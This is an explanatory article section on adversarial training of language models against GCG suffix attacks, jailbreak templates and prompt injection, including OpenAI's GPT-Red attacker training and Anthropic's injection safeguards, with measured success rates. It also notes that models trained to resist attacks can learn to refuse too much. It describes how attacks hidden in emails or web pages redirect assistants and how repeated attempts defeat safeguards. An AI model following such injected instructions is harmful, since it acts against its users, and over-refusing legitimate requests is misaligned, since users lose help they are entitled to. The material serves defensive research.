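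Text also has no equivalent of the ℓ∞ norm. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can preserve the meaning even if it changes every word. Researchers therefore tend to limit where the attacker may write instead of measuring how much the text has changed. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) left the original text intact and let the attacker insert a short string of tokens. In two of their tasks, the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after a certain point, so the added string cannot change the right answer. For the other tasks, they checked this by hand on a random sample.

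Researchers and developers find adversarial prompts by running gradient searches, by having a second language model rewrite a prompt after seeing the target's response, and by employing people to look for weaknesses. If the target is a classifier, they add the altered text to the training data with its original label. An assistant that writes free text can respond acceptably in many ways, so developers either train it on examples of good responses or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the better of the model's own responses to make them more likely.

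The reward has to be designed carefully. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn in *IH-Challenge* that models can learn to refuse too much, which helps them resist attacks but makes them less useful as assistants. Unnecessary refusals correspond to an image classifier's errors on clean images, and a robustness figure means little without the rate of such refusals.

### Perturbing internal representations

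A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its layers then transform. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change by small amounts, so a trainer can attack them directly with PGD. Continuous adversarial training usually perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers inside a later layer.

The trainer then doesn't need to try out replacement tokens, so each attack step takes about 44 times less compute by the estimates above. Howe and colleagues cite two such methods from 2024 as finding attacked examples with less compute than GCG. They did not test either one, but suggest that switching to one could give the defender the advantage in compute.

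The drawback is that a perturbed embedding may not match any text an attacker could type, so training can use capacity to resist inputs that nobody can produce. Suppose the two-pixel classifier from earlier sections instead reads a word with embedding (0.8, 0.2). With weights (1, 2) and a limit of 0.5, the attack moves the embedding to (0.3, −0.3), and the score drops from 1.2 to −0.3. But if the only other word within the limit is at (0.4, 0.3), the lowest score a real attacker can reach is 1.0, and the classifier is still right.

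The limit can also exclude real attacks. A word at (−1, 0.3) has a score of −0.4 and fools the classifier, but it is much too far away for the training attack to reach. Training attacks that take little compute may still produce a robust model, since a model that tolerates many directions of change may also tolerate new wording. That robustness has to be tested on actual text, because a low loss on perturbed embeddings does not establish it.

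### Training classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic of the experiments with real text. They used ten models from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several from Alibaba's newer Qwen2.5 family. They turned each model into a classifier and trained it on 20,000 examples of a task. There were six tasks:

- deciding whether an email is spam
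- deciding whether a film review is positive
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations
- choosing the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- deciding which of two words is longer

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On the film review task, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word length task, size made no difference.

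The adversarial training then went in rounds:

1. Attack some of the original training texts with GCG, using the current model, and add 200 new attacked examples to a pool.
2. Put together 1,000 training examples from the pool and the clean data.
3. Train on them, save the model and start the next round.

The first round used 200 attacked examples and 800 clean ones. By the fourth round these proportions had reversed, and they stayed that way. From then on the pool held more attacked examples than a round could use, so Howe and colleagues favoured those that were recent and had a high loss. Keeping older examples in the pool should limit forgetting, as replaying old attacks did for image classifiers. Howe and colleagues also lengthened the attack from 8 steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed length soon had trouble succeeding.

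On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean validation texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas on CIFAR-10 adversarial training clearly lowers clean accuracy. This is possibly because a classifier can learn to ignore a string of gibberish without losing useful information. There was no sign of robust overfitting, but even the smallest models trained for only 60 rounds, which is as many examples as three passes through the original training set.

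Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attack examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute, because each attack and update uses more of it in a large model. Large models that started out more robust than smaller ones stayed that way, but the gap did not widen.

Adversarial training that used only 0.001% of the compute of pretraining (the long initial training on general text) cut the success rate of attacks on the spam classifiers from about 50% to less than 10%. These attacks used a millionth of the compute of pretraining.

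### Which changes to the attack the training covered

During training, the attack string always came at the end of the text. Howe and colleagues then varied the attack to see how far the protection extended.

The robustness gained from adversarial training held up well against a GCG attack with twice as many steps. It also held up well against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string token by token without using gradients, and this was about equally true for models of all sizes.

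Training on random strings helped much less, as does training on random noise for images. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit simply from seeing unexpected text at the end of the input, and that larger models no longer need this exposure.

Moving the string made the biggest difference. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, training on strings at the end did not reliably protect a model of any size. Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model because it was expensive, but the failure across all sizes is hard to attribute to chance. The models had not learned to ignore irrelevant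 strings in general, much as KataGo had learned only particular shapes of ring.

Varying the position during training would probably close this particular gap, but the developer has to anticipate each such variation or find an attacker that produces it.

### Attack compute against defence compute

More adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but an attacker can also spend more. To compare the two, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

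attack compute needed ∝ (defence compute)^s.

If s were 1, doubling the defence budget would double the attacker's costs. The measured slopes were below 1 for every model size.

If the slope is 0.5, for example, then when the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker needs 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as much compute to keep a 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles their compute, they have 1.41 times what they need, and the success rate rises. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success grow roughly as a power of attack compute. If that exponent were 1, the success rate would rise from 2% to 2.8%. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, while the attacker needs only 32 times as much to stay at 2%.

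The attacker therefore has the advantage at a fixed model size, but larger models shift the whole line towards higher attack compute. In another made-up example, after 1,000 units of compute go into adversarial training, an attacker might need one unit against a small model and four against a larger one. The slope is below 1 in both cases, but if the line keeps shifting as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending. Howe and colleagues offer this only as a possibility.

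That extrapolation calls for caution. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack or its position differed from the one in training. The axes also aren't directly comparable, because one shows the compute for the defender's whole training run and the other shows the compute for attacking a single text. A defender trains once and may face millions of attacks. However, an attacker who needs only one success can try many texts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

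### Model size and robustness in two 2026 studies

Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured an attack's compute separately from its success, this time for chat models that are supposed to refuse harmful requests. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with GCG and with ready-made templates that disguise a request, and allowed up to ten steps. Compute is in trillions of operations per prompt.

| Parameters | GCG: compute to reach 50% success | GCG: success within ten steps | Templates: compute to reach 50% success | Templates: success within ten steps |
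|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Most of the 20-fold rise in the compute needed for GCG comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each attack step takes about 15 times as much compute, so the number of steps rose by only about a third. The lower success rate is better evidence that the larger model resists GCG. Size gave very little protection against templates on either measure, so a sensible attacker would choose them.

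This study compared a Qwen3 model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning on attack prompts in ordinary language. It did not include adversarial training with GCG. Against the trained version, the success rate of templates fell slightly, from 86% to 83%, and that of attacks written by another language model fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the rise to the difference between GCG's odd strings and the natural language used in training. This is only one pair of models, but the result agrees with the image experiments, in which gaining protection against one kind of attack sometimes reduced protection against another.

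Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 250 harmful prompts each. They report that size does not significantly predict robustness. Larger models did tend to be more robust (the correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, p = 0.12), but seven models are too few to tell whether this was due to chance.

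The models also came from five developers with different training methods. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters gave at least partly harmful answers to 62.0% of the prompts, twice the rate of a Llama model less than half its size. The scoring is also uncertain, because a language model judged the answers and nobody had yet checked its judgements properly against those of people. Searching for standard refusal phrases instead gave a success rate of 40.8% against one Llama model, compared with 18.4% from the language model judge, partly because the search missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. The study is weak evidence either way on the effect of model size, but it shows that attack success rates for free text can depend on how the answers are scored.

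### Training assistants against prompt injection

Adversarial training of deployed assistants has focused on prompt injection, in which an attacker gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides the instructions in something the assistant reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the user types instructions meant to override the developer's rules. Both can do real harm when the assistant can send messages or handle private files.

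OpenAI's IH-Challenge is one of the clearest tests of adversarial training because it compares the same model with and without the training. "IH" stands for instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among instructions from the system, the developer, the user and outside tools. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on attacks generated during training. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so failures fell by nearly two thirds. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, with little loss of general ability.

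Robustness figures also depend on whether the attacks in the test can adapt to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind evaluates its Gemini models with attacks that adapt. Attacks from a fixed set are easier to resist, just as image attacks made on another network are. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks adapted to each defence beat 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests of those defences had reported almost no failures.

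### Training the attacker too

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that models trained on a fixed set of attacks quickly overfit to its patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI therefore trains language models to do the attacking. By December 2025, it was using one against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). When the attacker found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent on it and released the updated version to users. The announcement gives no figures for the improvement.

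GPT-Red is a much larger version of this idea. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it as an attacker, with about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. The training is a game between the attacker and a varied group of defending models:

1. Choose a task for the defender, such as handling email, and one place where the attacker may write.
2. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender, revise them and submit one.
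3. Check that the attack obeys the rules, and give the attacker no reward if it doesn't.
4. Let the defender carry on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. Reward the attacker if the attack works. Reward the defender for resisting the attack and finishing the task.
6. Update both models and start again.

In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues compared this with training against attackers whose weights stayed fixed. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was also learning. Variety among the defenders also mattered, because an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which would have made its examples less useful for training.

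OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a model from mid-2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a public summary, reports that one class of direct injection succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, the new model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

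These figures compare different models, so other changes between versions may account for part of the improvement. GPT-5.1 is at least a reasonable baseline, since OpenAI began using attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors only in later versions.

Wallace and colleagues also held back some of the training material to test whether the robustness was general. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left out of training one dataset from each area of use, and the whole area of agentic coding, where the model works on software with access to files and tools. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. It resisted every attack in a separate set written by people.

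That gap suggests that attacks written by people are no longer a demanding test. On a similar set of scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in such scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. (The 84% counts scenarios and the 4% counts attempts, so the real improvement is smaller than it looks.)

GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during these tests, which made them much stronger than a fixed set of attacks. But OpenAI had trained it only against models up to GPT-5.5. In the Go experiments, a patched program often beat the attacker it had trained on and then lost to a new one trained against the patched program. The corresponding test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker against it.

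### Safeguards and repeated attempts

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding its Claude models for recognising and refusing instructions hidden in simulated web pages. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published attack success rates for its browser extension against an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards include separate classifiers that scan the model's input for hidden instructions.

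| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The first column comes closest to measuring the effect of training, but the models in it also differ in many other ways. Sonnet did not improve from one version to the next. Better safeguards lowered the rate by a factor of about five for every model, far more than the difference between any two models.

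Results also depend on how many times the attacker may try. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, nearly every attack would have succeeded within 20 attempts. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently, while others succeeded after repeated attempts.

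Later models have done better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The browser result is for Anthropic's own software, so it may not be due to training alone. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

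Real attackers, however, choose their attacks deliberately. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks the companies' training makes injections much harder, but warns that even 6,000 failed attempts do not rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. In September 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5 in its automatic mode. Rehberger said the attack worked about 80% of the time.
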